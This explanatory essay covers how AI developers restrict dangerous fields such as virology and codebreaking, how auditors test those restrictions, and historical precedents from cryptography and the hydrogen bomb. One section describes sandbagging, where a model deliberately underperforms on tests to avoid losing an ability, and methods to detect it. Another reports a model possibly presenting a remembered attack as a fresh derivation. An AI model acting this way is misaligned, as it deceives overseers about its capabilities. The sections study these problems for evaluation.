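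The stronger argument behind the complaint about tools is that even a perfect filter would leave a model able to look up the missing facts and reason from them. The developer would then need to train the model not to do so, or monitor its use, and if either safeguard worked well enough, the filter might be unnecessary. This is a fair criticism of filtering for a closed model, although the filter could still help when the monitor failed. The criticism is much weaker for an open-weight model, because the developer can rely on neither safeguard.

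## How can a restriction be audited?

A developer that says it has kept virology out of a model is claiming that the model lacks ability in virology, that it will still lack it after someone has tried to restore it, and that it works as well as before on other subjects. An outsider can test these claims on the finished model or inspect how the developer trained it.

### Question sets

The cheapest test is a set of questions. WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the test that Li and colleagues built, has 1,273 questions with four options each. A model that guesses gets 25 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of

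√(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,273) ≈ 0.012.

About 95 per cent of such models would score within 2.4 percentage points (1.96 standard deviations) of the average, so a score between 22.6 and 27.4 per cent is consistent with pure guessing.

A score near chance is also consistent with some knowledge. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest, its average score is 0.25 + 0.75*k*. A model that can answer 40 questions without guessing averages 27.4 per cent, so it has about an even chance of being judged to lack the knowledge, and all 40 questions could concern the same pathogen. Scoring each topic separately is of limited help, because the margin of error on a topic with 100 questions is 8.5 points.

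Wrong beliefs can also hide knowledge on a multiple-choice test. Suppose a model knows a fifth of the answers but gets only one in 16 of the other questions right, because it usually picks a tempting wrong option. Its score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0625, or 25 per cent, the same as the expected score from guessing on a test with four options per question.

Test-taking tricks, by contrast, raise scores. EleutherAI's two versions of WMDP-Bio have 868 and 1,076 questions, so their margins are 2.9 and 2.6 points. The filtered models score about ten points above chance on the first version and close to chance on the second, so they fail the first and pass the second.

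### Prediction loss

An auditor can also measure how badly the model predicts unseen text from the restricted field. This error is called the loss. Every token provides a measurement, so the average is precise, and the test works even on models too weak to answer questions.

Raw losses are hard to interpret, because a model needs far less training to get from 10 to 9 than from 3 to 2. Shilov and colleagues therefore converted losses into computation. They trained four unfiltered models of different sizes and fitted the curve

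ℓ = α*C*^(−β),

where ℓ is the loss, *C* is the computation used in training, and α and β are constants. Solving for *C* gives the computation at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss as the restricted one. If β were 0.1 (an invented value), getting from 10 to 9 would take 2.9 times as much computation, and getting from 3 to 2 would take 58 times as much.

Rathi and Radford calculated their compute slowdown similarly, by interpolating between their unfiltered models. For either calculation, an auditor needs a family of unrestricted models trained on similar data, which usually only the developer can supply.

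The average can also hide the details that matter most, so loss is a good measure of how well a model knows a whole field but doesn't reliably show whether it knows a single dangerous fact. If 20 tokens in a 5,000-token paper give the crucial quantities, and filtering raises the model's loss on those 20 from 1 to 5, the paper's average rises by only 0.016.

### Practical tasks

Practical tasks come closer to real misuse, but they are expensive, so auditors can run only a few. If a model fails all of 50 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 5.8 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail all 50 about one time in 20.

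The auditor also has to decide what the model may look up. EleutherAI had a language model write 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with a supplied abstract. Asking them without the abstract measures what the model has stored, and asking them with it measures whether the model can use what someone gives it. An audit should report both results, since EleutherAI's filtered models did badly without the abstract and well with it.

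### Retraining and the recovery cost

To find out whether an ability stays absent, the auditor has to try to restore it. One useful way to express the recovery cost is as a ratio:

*R* = restricted text needed to restore the ability ÷ restricted text the unrestricted model learned it from.

If *R* is close to 1, the restricted model has to learn the field almost from the beginning. If *R* is close to 0, the knowledge was probably still in the model. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, *R* was about 0.67 for gradient routing and 0.09 for unlearning.

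This ratio measures how thoroughly the developer removed the knowledge, but not whether an attacker can afford to restore it, which depends on the attacker's budget. If restoring an ability costs $2,000, the restriction will probably stop a hobbyist with $200, but a criminal group with $20,000 or a government could easily afford to restore it. An auditor's report that a restriction "holds" is therefore of little use unless it names a budget.

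EleutherAI's retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The researchers found no earlier study of comparable open-weight models that had tried as hard to undo safeguards, so some safeguards may have seemed durable because they had been tested less heavily. If an ability has not returned by the end of a test, the amount of retraining is only a lower limit on what recovery would take. Publishing scores after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 training steps would be more informative, because readers could judge the safeguard against whatever attacker they have in mind. Estimates of an attacker's effort should also include finding suitable text and trying different training settings.

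### Comparison with an unrestricted twin

A low score might mean only that the model is weak. Auditors can check by testing an unrestricted model with the same design and amount of training. If that model also scores 27 per cent, they cannot tell from the test whether the restriction had any effect. EleutherAI kept training its unfiltered model until it reached 50 per cent on the original WMDP-Bio, so that filtering could produce a measurable drop in score.

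Auditors also need the twin to check that the rest of the model is intact. EleutherAI used a general test with 57 subjects. It scored high-school and college biology separately from the 53 subjects furthest from the restricted field, and left out virology and one other subject because they overlapped with what the filter was supposed to remove.

An auditor who finds no significant damage may have asked too few questions. If two models each get about 60 per cent on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is 4.3 points, so a real loss of three or four points could easily go unnoticed. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers question by question narrows the margin.

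Cost is the obstacle, because training a twin of a leading model requires a second pretraining run. A developer could train pairs of small models instead, but the auditor would then have to assume that the results carry over to the large one.

### When a model hides what it knows

All of these tests assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model that detects a test, and predicts that a high score will lead its developer to remove an ability, might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A question set is a weak safeguard because a model that could answer all 1,273 questions correctly can still pick options at random. The score reveals sandbagging only if it is well below chance. A score of 5 per cent, for example, is suspicious because a model must be able to identify many of the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

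A better check is to retrain the model on correct answers about some pathogens and then ask it about unrelated ones. A few hundred answers cannot teach the model thousands of other facts, so a jump in accuracy on the unrelated questions from 25 to 60 per cent would suggest that those facts were already in the model. Such training also teaches test-taking tricks, so the auditor should give the same training to a model known to lack information about the field and compare the gains.

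Sandbagging is mainly a concern for models that were trained on the field and later trained to unlearn it or to refuse. A model whose training data was filtered well has much less knowledge of the field to hide, though it could still hide what it can work out.

### Tests of codebreaking

Mathematics needs different tests because the dangerous ability is finding an attack, which takes more than knowing old ones. AICrypto, a fairly early test of cryptographic skill, shows how much these two abilities can differ. It has 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 puzzles in which the solver exploits a planted weakness to recover a hidden string, and 30 proofs that a program grades against a marking scheme. AICrypto tested 17 models, including OpenAI's o3, and human experts.

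| AICrypto task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 97.8% | 94.1% (best expert) |
| Puzzles | 56.0% | 81.2% (average) |
| Proofs | 85.4% | 94.0% (average) |

Models that beat the best expert on textbook knowledge were still well behind experts at codebreaking. Those models are now old, but the gap suggests that multiple-choice tests are a poor way to judge a restriction on codebreaking.

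Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, set models to work on real cryptographic schemes, most of them unsuccessful candidates from NIST competitions. Each of the 191 tasks works as follows:

1. The model receives the scheme's source code and documentation.
2. It chooses a goal from a list, such as recovering a key or forging a message.
3. It writes an attack program, which can send permitted queries to a separate program that holds the secrets.
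4. The testers run the attack again on new secrets and count the scheme as broken if it succeeds.

No person has to judge the answer. If the goal is a yes-or-no guess, the attack must be right in at least 17 of 20 runs, which pure guessing achieves in about one of every 780 sets of 20 runs.

Researchers had already published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. With a few exceptions, Fluri and colleagues could find none on the other 142. They tested these at full strength and in three weakened versions, because a full-strength scheme may be impossible to break. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of two runs of two hours each.

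| Model | Known attack | Weakened, easiest | Weakened, hardest | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 16.9% | 8.9% |

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can already download much of this ability.

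The last column needs careful reading because most of the attacks did not exploit a flaw in a scheme's design. Together the models broke 14 schemes at full strength, but ten of those attacks exploited programming errors in the supplied code and two exploited gaps in the specification. The other two, on SpoC and KINDI, used design flaws that, as far as the researchers know, nobody had reported before. Two models found the SpoC flaw independently, and their attack recovers the whole key after two queries.

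When Mythos 5 had 16 hours per task instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, up from 42. Of the other schemes, it broke at least one version of 75, up from 61. In most of the newly solved cases, the model had already found the weakness in the two-hour run and only needed more time to exploit it. An auditor with a two-hour limit would have underestimated what the model could do.

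Auditors need access as much as they need time. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work, and they got access to Mythos 5 only through co-authors at Anthropic. An outside auditor without such help would measure the safeguards but learn almost nothing about the model's underlying ability.

### Recall, rediscovery and discovery

A model that breaks a scheme with a known attack may have read about the attack in training, and the models' written reasoning does not show whether this happened. While working on one scheme, Mythos 5 wrote, "known attacks exist. But I must work from first principles". The test's rules forbade it to search for published attacks, so it may have presented something it remembered as a fresh derivation.

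AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, provides a cleaner comparison because cryptographers published an efficient attack on its core function in May 2026, after the reported end of the tested models' training data. The attack recovers a secret from several outputs computed with that secret, which is harder with fewer outputs. The published method works with only 11. Two models succeeded with about 256 outputs and two others with 25, using a trick that is not in the paper. None succeeded with 15 or fewer, and none found the paper's main method.

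This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing whether a model can rebuild an attack missing from its training data, and the models could rebuild part of one. But they had been trained on a lot of other cryptanalysis, so a model trained without any might do worse.

The ability to discover new attacks is even harder to test. Questions with known answers can only cover attacks that someone has already found, and the most damaging attack would be one that nobody has found. If a model fails to break a full-strength scheme, the model may be incapable, or the scheme may have no practical weakness. Fluri and colleagues concede that they can never be sure whether models have reached the limit of what is possible on these schemes.

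Spending more reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Anthropic spent about $100,000 on each of its attacks on HAWK and reduced AES. At that rate, trying all 142 schemes with no known practical attack would cost about $14 million, and a failure would still apply only to that model with those instructions. Different instructions can change the result. An auditor who stopped after Mythos Preview's first runs on AES would have wrongly recorded that the model lacked an ability it showed after a few more messages.

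Benchmarks of this kind also miss theoretical attacks that nobody can run, such as the one on AES. Fluri and colleagues suggest stating the goals in a formal language so that a program could check a proof that an attack works. Even then, an auditor could certify only that they found nothing after a stated amount of effort on stated targets.

### Inspecting the data and the filter

Because tests of behaviour leave many questions unanswered, an auditor may want to inspect the training data. In 2025 EleutherAI noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how, how much, or how well it worked.

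An auditor with access to the corpus can read a sample of what the filter kept. In the invented corpus used earlier to illustrate filtering, which had 400 million documents, a keyword search missed 20,000 hazardous ones. A random sample of 10,000 documents has only a 39 per cent chance of including any of them. If the sample included none, the corpus could still contain about 120,000.

Sampling where mistakes are likely is more efficient. In the same example, the classifier cleared about 30 million documents that the keyword search had flagged, and 7,600 of them were hazardous. A sample of 10,000 from this group has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one hazardous document. The auditor would still miss any hazardous documents that the keyword search never flagged, so it also makes sense to run the filter on hazardous documents written in unusual words or other languages.

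The inspection also has to cover later stages of training. For codebreaking, the problems used in reinforcement learning may matter most.

### Proving what a model was trained on

An auditor who inspects a clean corpus must still establish that the developer trained the model on that corpus and nothing else. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed verifying that a dataset was not used in training as an unsolved problem.

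Membership inference tries to detect restricted documents from a model's behaviour by looking for signs, such as unusually confident predictions, that the model was trained on a particular text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody knows how often such a method raises a false alarm, because measuring that would require a copy of the model trained without the text.

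Some researchers consider planted text a sounder basis for an audit. For example, the owner of a restricted database could generate 1,000 random strings and put one in the database. If a model assigns that string a higher probability than any of the other 999, the chance of this being a coincidence is one in 1,000. The test can expose a developer who used the database, but a negative result doesn't clear a developer, who may have deleted the string or found the same facts elsewhere.

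Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, approach the problem from the developer's side. They define a proof of training data as a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that certain data produced certain weights. Their version works roughly like this:

1. The developer computes the starting weights and the order of the data from a fingerprint of the whole dataset, so it cannot choose them later to fit a false account.
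2. It saves copies of the weights during training and gives them to the verifier, along with the data and code.
3. The verifier checks that each copy is unusually good at predicting the text that came just before it, as a model briefly is after training on something.
4. The verifier repeats any suspicious stretch of training and compares the resulting weights.

The checks add about 1.3 per cent to the cost of training, not counting the stretches of training that are repeated. They catch large deceptions but can miss a modest amount of extra data added in a few places, which is how data from a restricted field would appear. For example, the papers EleutherAI used for retraining come to about 150 million tokens, less than 0.03 per cent of its models' training text. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

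In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) aim to catch smaller additions. Their software records a fingerprint of the data and the weights at every training update, links the records so that nobody can alter one unnoticed, and repeats a random sample of updates to check them. The software lengthened training by at most 19 per cent on models of up to 2 billion weights.

The chance of detection depends on how many updates the developer hides data in. Suppose that repeating an update always exposes any hidden data in it and that the software repeats 1 per cent of updates. If *n* updates contain hidden data, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^*n*. This is 99.3 per cent if the data is spread over 500 updates. But if each update holds 4 million tokens, an invented but plausible figure, 150 million tokens of hidden data fit into 38 updates, and the chance falls to 32 per cent.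 Repeating 10 per cent of updates would raise it to 98 per cent but require more computation.

The checks a verifier can make also depend on what the developer discloses. If the developer discloses the data and the model, the verifier can confirm either that a text was used or that it was not. With only the weights, the verifier can still check for undeclared use of a text. If the verifier can access the model only through a company's website, they cannot certify anything with this method.

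For a restricted field, the larger limitation is that fingerprints match only exact text. A verifier can confirm that a particular virology paper is absent but would miss a paraphrase of it. Catching paraphrases requires running a classifier over the declared data, which companies are reluctant to hand over. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, might solve this problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto (2026)* describes a scheme called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights, and auditors later ask for the result of any calculation on them, such as a count of the documents a virology classifier flags. But proving a training run this way is substantially harder than proving a single model answer, and Liu and Sharma judge existing methods too slow for practical use.

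Even a perfect proof would establish only what a model had been trained on, not what it could work out for itself. (These proofs also rely on cryptography, so a model that was good enough at codebreaking could undermine the evidence that nobody had taught it.)

### What the law lets an auditor see

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The official template covers the main datasets, the most heavily used web domains and the steps taken to remove illegal material. It does not require companies to list the lawful subjects they left out, which could include virology or lattices. The act also requires more detailed technical documentation, including how the company filtered its data. This documentation need not be made public, but the EU's AI Office can demand to see it. The office can also evaluate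 a model or appoint independent experts to do so.

Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. A company could probably explain the cleaning or modification in one sentence. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since the same month, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. It also forbids them to make materially false statements about whether they follow the framework. A developer that promised in its framework to filter out virology would therefore have a legal reason to do so, but the act does not require that promise.

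None of these rules requires a developer to prove that it excluded a field. An outside auditor who checks a company against its own framework will examine a filter only if the framework mentions one. The auditor will test how long the restriction survives retraining only if someone has decided which attackers it should stop.

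## What does restricting a field cost, and who should decide?

A restriction that stops attackers also takes something from everyone else, so somebody has to decide whether it is worth the loss. The United States has faced this decision on a large scale twice. It tried to restrict cryptography from the 1970s to 2000, mostly without success. It has also tried to keep the design of nuclear weapons secret since the 1940s, and few countries have built them.

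### The dispute over cryptography papers

Until the 1970s, governments and armies did nearly all serious work on codes. The NSA had two jobs, reading foreign communications and protecting American ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the ideas behind public-key cryptography. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), drawing on a declassified history of the NSA, reports that the agency regarded their technique as classified, even though it accepted that they had developed it independently, without any secret material.

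In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that was publishing cryptography research, warning that it might be breaking the laws on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982) notes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research, and that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own. Hellman had earlier asked the agency's staff which topics he should avoid, and they would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer advised him to present his students' papers himself at a conference that October, because a professor could survive a long court case more easily than a student. He did so with the students beside him on stage, and nobody prosecuted them.

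The government also used patent law. When George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered him to keep its workings secret or face two years in prison. The order gave no reason, no end date and no route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. Both cases caused an uproar, and the government lifted the orders in 1978.

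Controlling research money worked little better. The NSA reviewed proposals sent to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American science. In 1980 the agency warned that publishing the likely results of projects by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of RSA's inventors, would seriously harm national security. The foundation funded both projects anyway. The agency had approved the earlier grant that Rivest used to develop RSA because, according to its own history, his proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". A company's rule about which problems its staff may pose to a model can fail in the same way.

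Inman tried to get a law against publishing such research, but it had no chance in Congress. As a compromise, a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, with the NSA's lawyer, proposed a voluntary system. Authors would send their papers to the agency when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain any objection as far as it could, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member panel, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to take part or comply. Davida, the only member of the group to dissent, feared that the system would become compulsory.

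By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases amicably with the authors. So the system placed little burden on researchers, but there is little sign that it protected anything. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. The arrangement lasted about a decade and, as Inman recalled, broke down when the uses of cryptography multiplied.

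### Export controls in court

The export rules lasted longer. They treated encryption software as a weapon and counted publishing it on the internet as an export, because a foreigner might read it. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that officials had also applied export rules to academic research presented at open scientific meetings in the United States.

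Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an export licence for the program, the paper describing it and the plain-English instructions. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs.

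American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, but they will accept a licensing system with three safeguards. Any delay must be short and fixed, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. The export rules failed this test. Officials had 90 days to decide, but the limit no longer applied if they referred the application to the president. They could refuse whenever an export conflicted with "national security and foreign policy interests", which hardly limited them, and no court could review a refusal. The judges also cited evidence that some people in the field had begun to censor themselves.

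The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion within months so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 a judge ended the case because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

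Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, also won less than people often suppose. He wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course. Officials let him export a printed chapter containing code but said an electronic version could require a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, agreed that the US Constitution protects source code as speech. But it sent the case back to a lower court to consider the relaxed export rules, and added that national security can outweigh free speech if the government shows that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it.

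Neither case gave researchers a final right to publish. Politics and commerce did at least as much as the two cases to loosen the controls. President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Department of Commerce in 1996, and the government relaxed the rules again in January 2000.

### What the controls delayed

The controls did little to slow the spread of the ideas. Within a year of Diffie and Hellman's paper, Rivest and his colleagues were offering a report on RSA to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

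The NSA was more successful at weakening the products people used. In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, which banks and other businesses used widely. The NSA wanted to cut the cipher's key from 64 bits to 48, and it settled with IBM on 56. An attacker can always try every key, and each bit removed halves the number of keys to try. The table is based on a trillion tries a second, far more than any computer of the time could make.

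| Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 64 bits (IBM's design) | 7 months |
| 56 bits (the compromise) | 20 hours |
| 48 bits (the NSA's proposal) | Less than 5 minutes |

In 1979 Inman publicly called the claim that the agency had weakened the standard "totally false". Declassified documents suggest his denial was misleading at best.

*NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes how the NSA worked against securing private communications from the 1980s until the mid-1990s, then began to help secure them. Even in the 2000s, however, the agency promoted an algorithm that was insecure, at least against the NSA itself. Export rules also led American companies to sell weaker encryption abroad than at home.

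It is hard to estimate how much the controls on encryption weakened security. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption at first, so adoption might have been slow even without controls. For the same reason, publication did less damage to American eavesdropping than he had feared. He has since changed his mind about priorities. After the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet, he said that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could provide encryption that protected companies as well as the government.

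The comparison with AI is limited, because the NSA was mainly holding back a means of defence, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are holding back attacks. Withholding an attack on RSA leaves everyone's messages as safe as they were, unless someone else finds the attack. The loss comes later and less directly, if defenders keep trusting a system they would have replaced had the attack been public.

### Why the hydrogen bomb was different

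The Atomic Energy Act requires secrecy for a category of information called Restricted Data, which includes "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. The government considers such information "born secret", meaning secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out from public sources.

Howard Morland, a journalist, tested that view. After two years of reading public material and interviewing physicists, he prepared in 1979 to explain the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine. The government sued to stop him. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, a federal court in Wisconsin temporarily banned publication of the article's technical parts. The judge conceded that Morland had probably not written a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb requires a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article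 might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys", and that a few years' delay can matter greatly with such a weapon. He also reasoned that banning a harmless article would damage press freedom, which people could later repair, while permitting a dangerous one might contribute to a nuclear war.

The ban lasted about six months. A student newspaper published a different account of the secret, the government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article that November.

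Little seems to have followed from the loss of the hydrogen bomb secret. Wellerstein, in *From classified to commonplace*, points out that no new country acquired a hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. Building one still required scarce materials, a large, well-staffed industry and experience with simpler nuclear weapons. The case is close to an experiment in which a government loses a secret and keeps the other barriers, although treaties and alliances also discouraged countries from building the bomb. Knowing the secret could still have saved a country years of work. The physicist Edward Teller pursued unworkable designs for nearly a decade before he and Stanislaw Ulam found one that worked.

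### When restriction holds

The two cases suggest that a restriction lasts longest when the knowledge is not enough by itself to do harm, few outsiders are likely to discover it, civilians have little use for it, and a censor can recognise it. The table applies these conditions to two fields that AI developers restrict.

| | Hydrogen bomb | Cryptography, 1970s to 1990s | Making pathogens more dangerous | Codebreaking with AI |
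|---|---|---|---|---|
| What else an attacker needs | Scarce materials, a large industry | A computer | A laboratory, materials, practical skill | A computer |
| Who else might discover it | Other governments | University researchers | A small number of specialists | Rival AI developers and their users |
| Civilian need | Almost none | Small, then enormous | Small | Large, for testing encryption |
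| Can a censor recognise it? | Usually | Often not | Usually, if the definition is narrow | Often not |

Codebreaking with AI looks much more like 1970s cryptography than like the atomic bomb. Wallerstein thought voluntary review suited cryptography then partly because the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. Codebreaking with AI is harder to restrict in this respect because a capable model lets people outside such a group do original work, as Anthropic's attack on HAWK showed.

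A restriction on codebreaking may only need to last until organisations have replaced RSA. After that, an attack on RSA can expose only old messages and systems that haven't been updated. Keeping an attack secret for three years may therefore be worthwhile, even if keeping it secret for 30 would be hopeless. No similar replacement will make knowledge of how to enhance a virus obsolete, so a restriction in biology has to hold for much longer, with the need for laboratory work as a second barrier to misuse.

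### What AI developers and their users give up

Most obviously, a restriction deprives honest people of help. Filters and classifiers already obstruct some legitimate biology and security research, and in the experiments on filtering medicine, models also lost some of their knowledge of biology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction slows medical research enough to cause 1,000 more deaths a year, and that the attack it guards against would kill a million people. The restriction saves lives on balance only if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 0.1 percentage points.

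A narrow filter could easily pass that test even if a broad one failed it. But developers are likely to misjudge the balance, because the harm a restriction causes is much harder to see than the harm it prevents. An attack would make headlines, but nobody can point to the patient who died because a vaccine arrived a year late. The NSA made a similar error in the 1970s. Inman was puzzled that academics cared about encryption, since the main buyers outside governments were drug dealers, and he learned that businesses would need it only when he visited California. Trusted access reduces this harm for people who qualify, but it doesn't help users whom nobody has yet thought to include.

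Developers who restrict their models may also lose customers to those who do not. If a rival offers the same ability, the restriction moves the business elsewhere without removing the danger. For example, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 can already break many cryptographic schemes with known attacks, so a rule that blocked only such attacks would protect very little. Restricting abilities that only the leading models have protects more, at least until other models catch up.

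Restrictions also concentrate knowledge. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government know which current encryption is weak, while Mozilla has to protect its browser's users without knowing the details. Such secrecy can also harm decisions about a technology, as the hydrogen bomb shows. In 1950 the American public could debate the morality of building the bomb, but Wellerstein describes two practical objections that officials kept secret. American cities, clustered on the coasts, were more vulnerable to the new weapon than Soviet ones, and building it would slow the production of atomic bombs while the country still had few.

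### The censorship objection

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods for restricting a model are themselves dual-use, because techniques that keep it from giving bomb-making instructions work equally well on historical facts and political opinions. They count data filtering among these techniques, and consider it the most expensive to misuse but also the one that changes a model most deeply.

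Most of Ball and Hackemann's evidence comes from China, where rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". The regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, about half on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann cite a Financial Times report that Chinese companies filter out "problematic" information and build lists of forbidden keywords. They also cite research in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in simplified Chinese, apparently because the state had already censored the available training text. In the United States, they point to Elon Musk's adjustments to the Grok model to fit his political views.

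This shows that governments and owners use such methods for political ends. It is weaker evidence that safety research helped them, because a censor can compile a keyword list without such research, and a government can ban a foreign model. Better classifiers could still make censorship cheaper and more precise.

Filtering may also suit censors better than it suits safety researchers. A capable model might rediscover a codebreaking method from ordinary algebra, but it can't work out what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 from general principles. It might still infer something from scattered hints, and a famous event is hard to filter out completely because it appears in so many documents. Filtering is also harder for users to notice than a refusal, because a model that has never read about an event may give no sign that anything is missing.

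Ball and Hackemann do not want to stop research on alignment. They count a restriction as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as access to information, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users. A restriction on methods for making viruses more transmissible need do neither, but the public has to be able to check that it goes no further. The standards in the Bernstein and Junger cases do not bind a private company choosing what to teach its own model, but they can be adapted into a reasonable test:

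1. The developer publishes the name of the restricted field and the harm it fears.
2. It shows that the harm is plausible and that the restriction would reduce it.
3. The restriction ends on a fixed date unless the developer makes the case again.
4. Outside reviewers can inspect the filter, hear complaints and publish their conclusions.

Publishing every detail of a filter could help an attacker, so the reviewers might see a full list of excluded topics while the public sees a general description. If even the description is secret, researchers may not know which topics to avoid. Hellman had this problem when he offered to avoid sensitive topics and the NSA would not name them. OpenAI and Anthropic have made a start by naming codebreaking as a restricted field, but they have published neither detailed criteria nor an end date.

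The test works only for developers who want the public to trust them, and a government that wants to censor would ignore it. For such cases, Ball and Hackemann recommend standard tests that detect missing information without the developer's help, and competition between many models, so that people can find in one what another leaves out. Competition could also weaken restrictions on dangerous knowledge, because a user who can go to another model for banned history may be able to do the same for banned virology. This conflict is smallest when the restriction is narrow, because developers with very different politics could agree to leave out instructions for making a virus more lethal, but they would not agree on a list of forbidden opinions.

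### Who might decide

| | Expertise | Legitimacy | Speed | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Know their models well, but may lack specialists in the field | Weak, since users have no vote or appeal | Days | To sell access and avoid scandal |
| Governments | Excellent in a few agencies | Strong, if an elected legislature sets the limits | Fast for orders, slow for laws | To keep useful abilities for themselves |
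| Scientific bodies | Best on the field itself | Moderate | Weeks | To keep research open |
| International agreement | Depends on the members | Broadest | Years | To sign and then cheat |

Developers have to make some of these decisions no matter who else is involved, because they discover a new ability first and can restrict it the same day. But they are judging their own product. They gain customers if they restrict too little, and when they restrict too much, they may be keeping a valuable ability for themselves.

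A government can give a restriction the force of law and the consent of voters. In the cryptography dispute, the government did neither very well, because the agency that judged the danger of publication also benefited from weak encryption. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* urged Congress to clarify the federal government's role in public cryptology. The same conflict of interest exists now. If an AI company tells an intelligence agency about a new attack, the agency may want to use it before anyone fixes the weakness.

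Scientists understand the field and usually have less to gain from secrecy, but they have biases too. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, told Corrigan-Gibbs that a researcher with a breakthrough is always "an interested party". Hellman regrets following his ego in the dispute instead of trying to work out what was right. Still, scientific review has a fairly good record. The voluntary system of the 1980s settled its few early disputes without going to court, and in November 2026 the Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed Anthropic's lattice attack within about two weeks of seeing it. During the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists suggested settling such conflicts out of court and warned that genetic engineering might one day raise the same problem.

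An international agreement is the only remedy for foreign rivals who don't restrict what their AI systems learn, and it is the hardest to enforce. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and secretly continued a huge weapons programme for another two decades. Checking what a foreign company left out of its training data would be much harder than measuring uranium, since existing methods struggle even when the developer cooperates.

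The best arrangement would probably divide the work. A legislature could name the few fields that justify a restriction and the harm each restriction must prevent, and an independent panel of scientists could draw the exact boundaries and hear appeals. Developers would apply the restrictions and could impose an emergency one that lapses after, say, 60 days unless the panel extends it. In 1980, the National Science Foundation gave the government the same amount of time to review Adleman's results before he could publish them.
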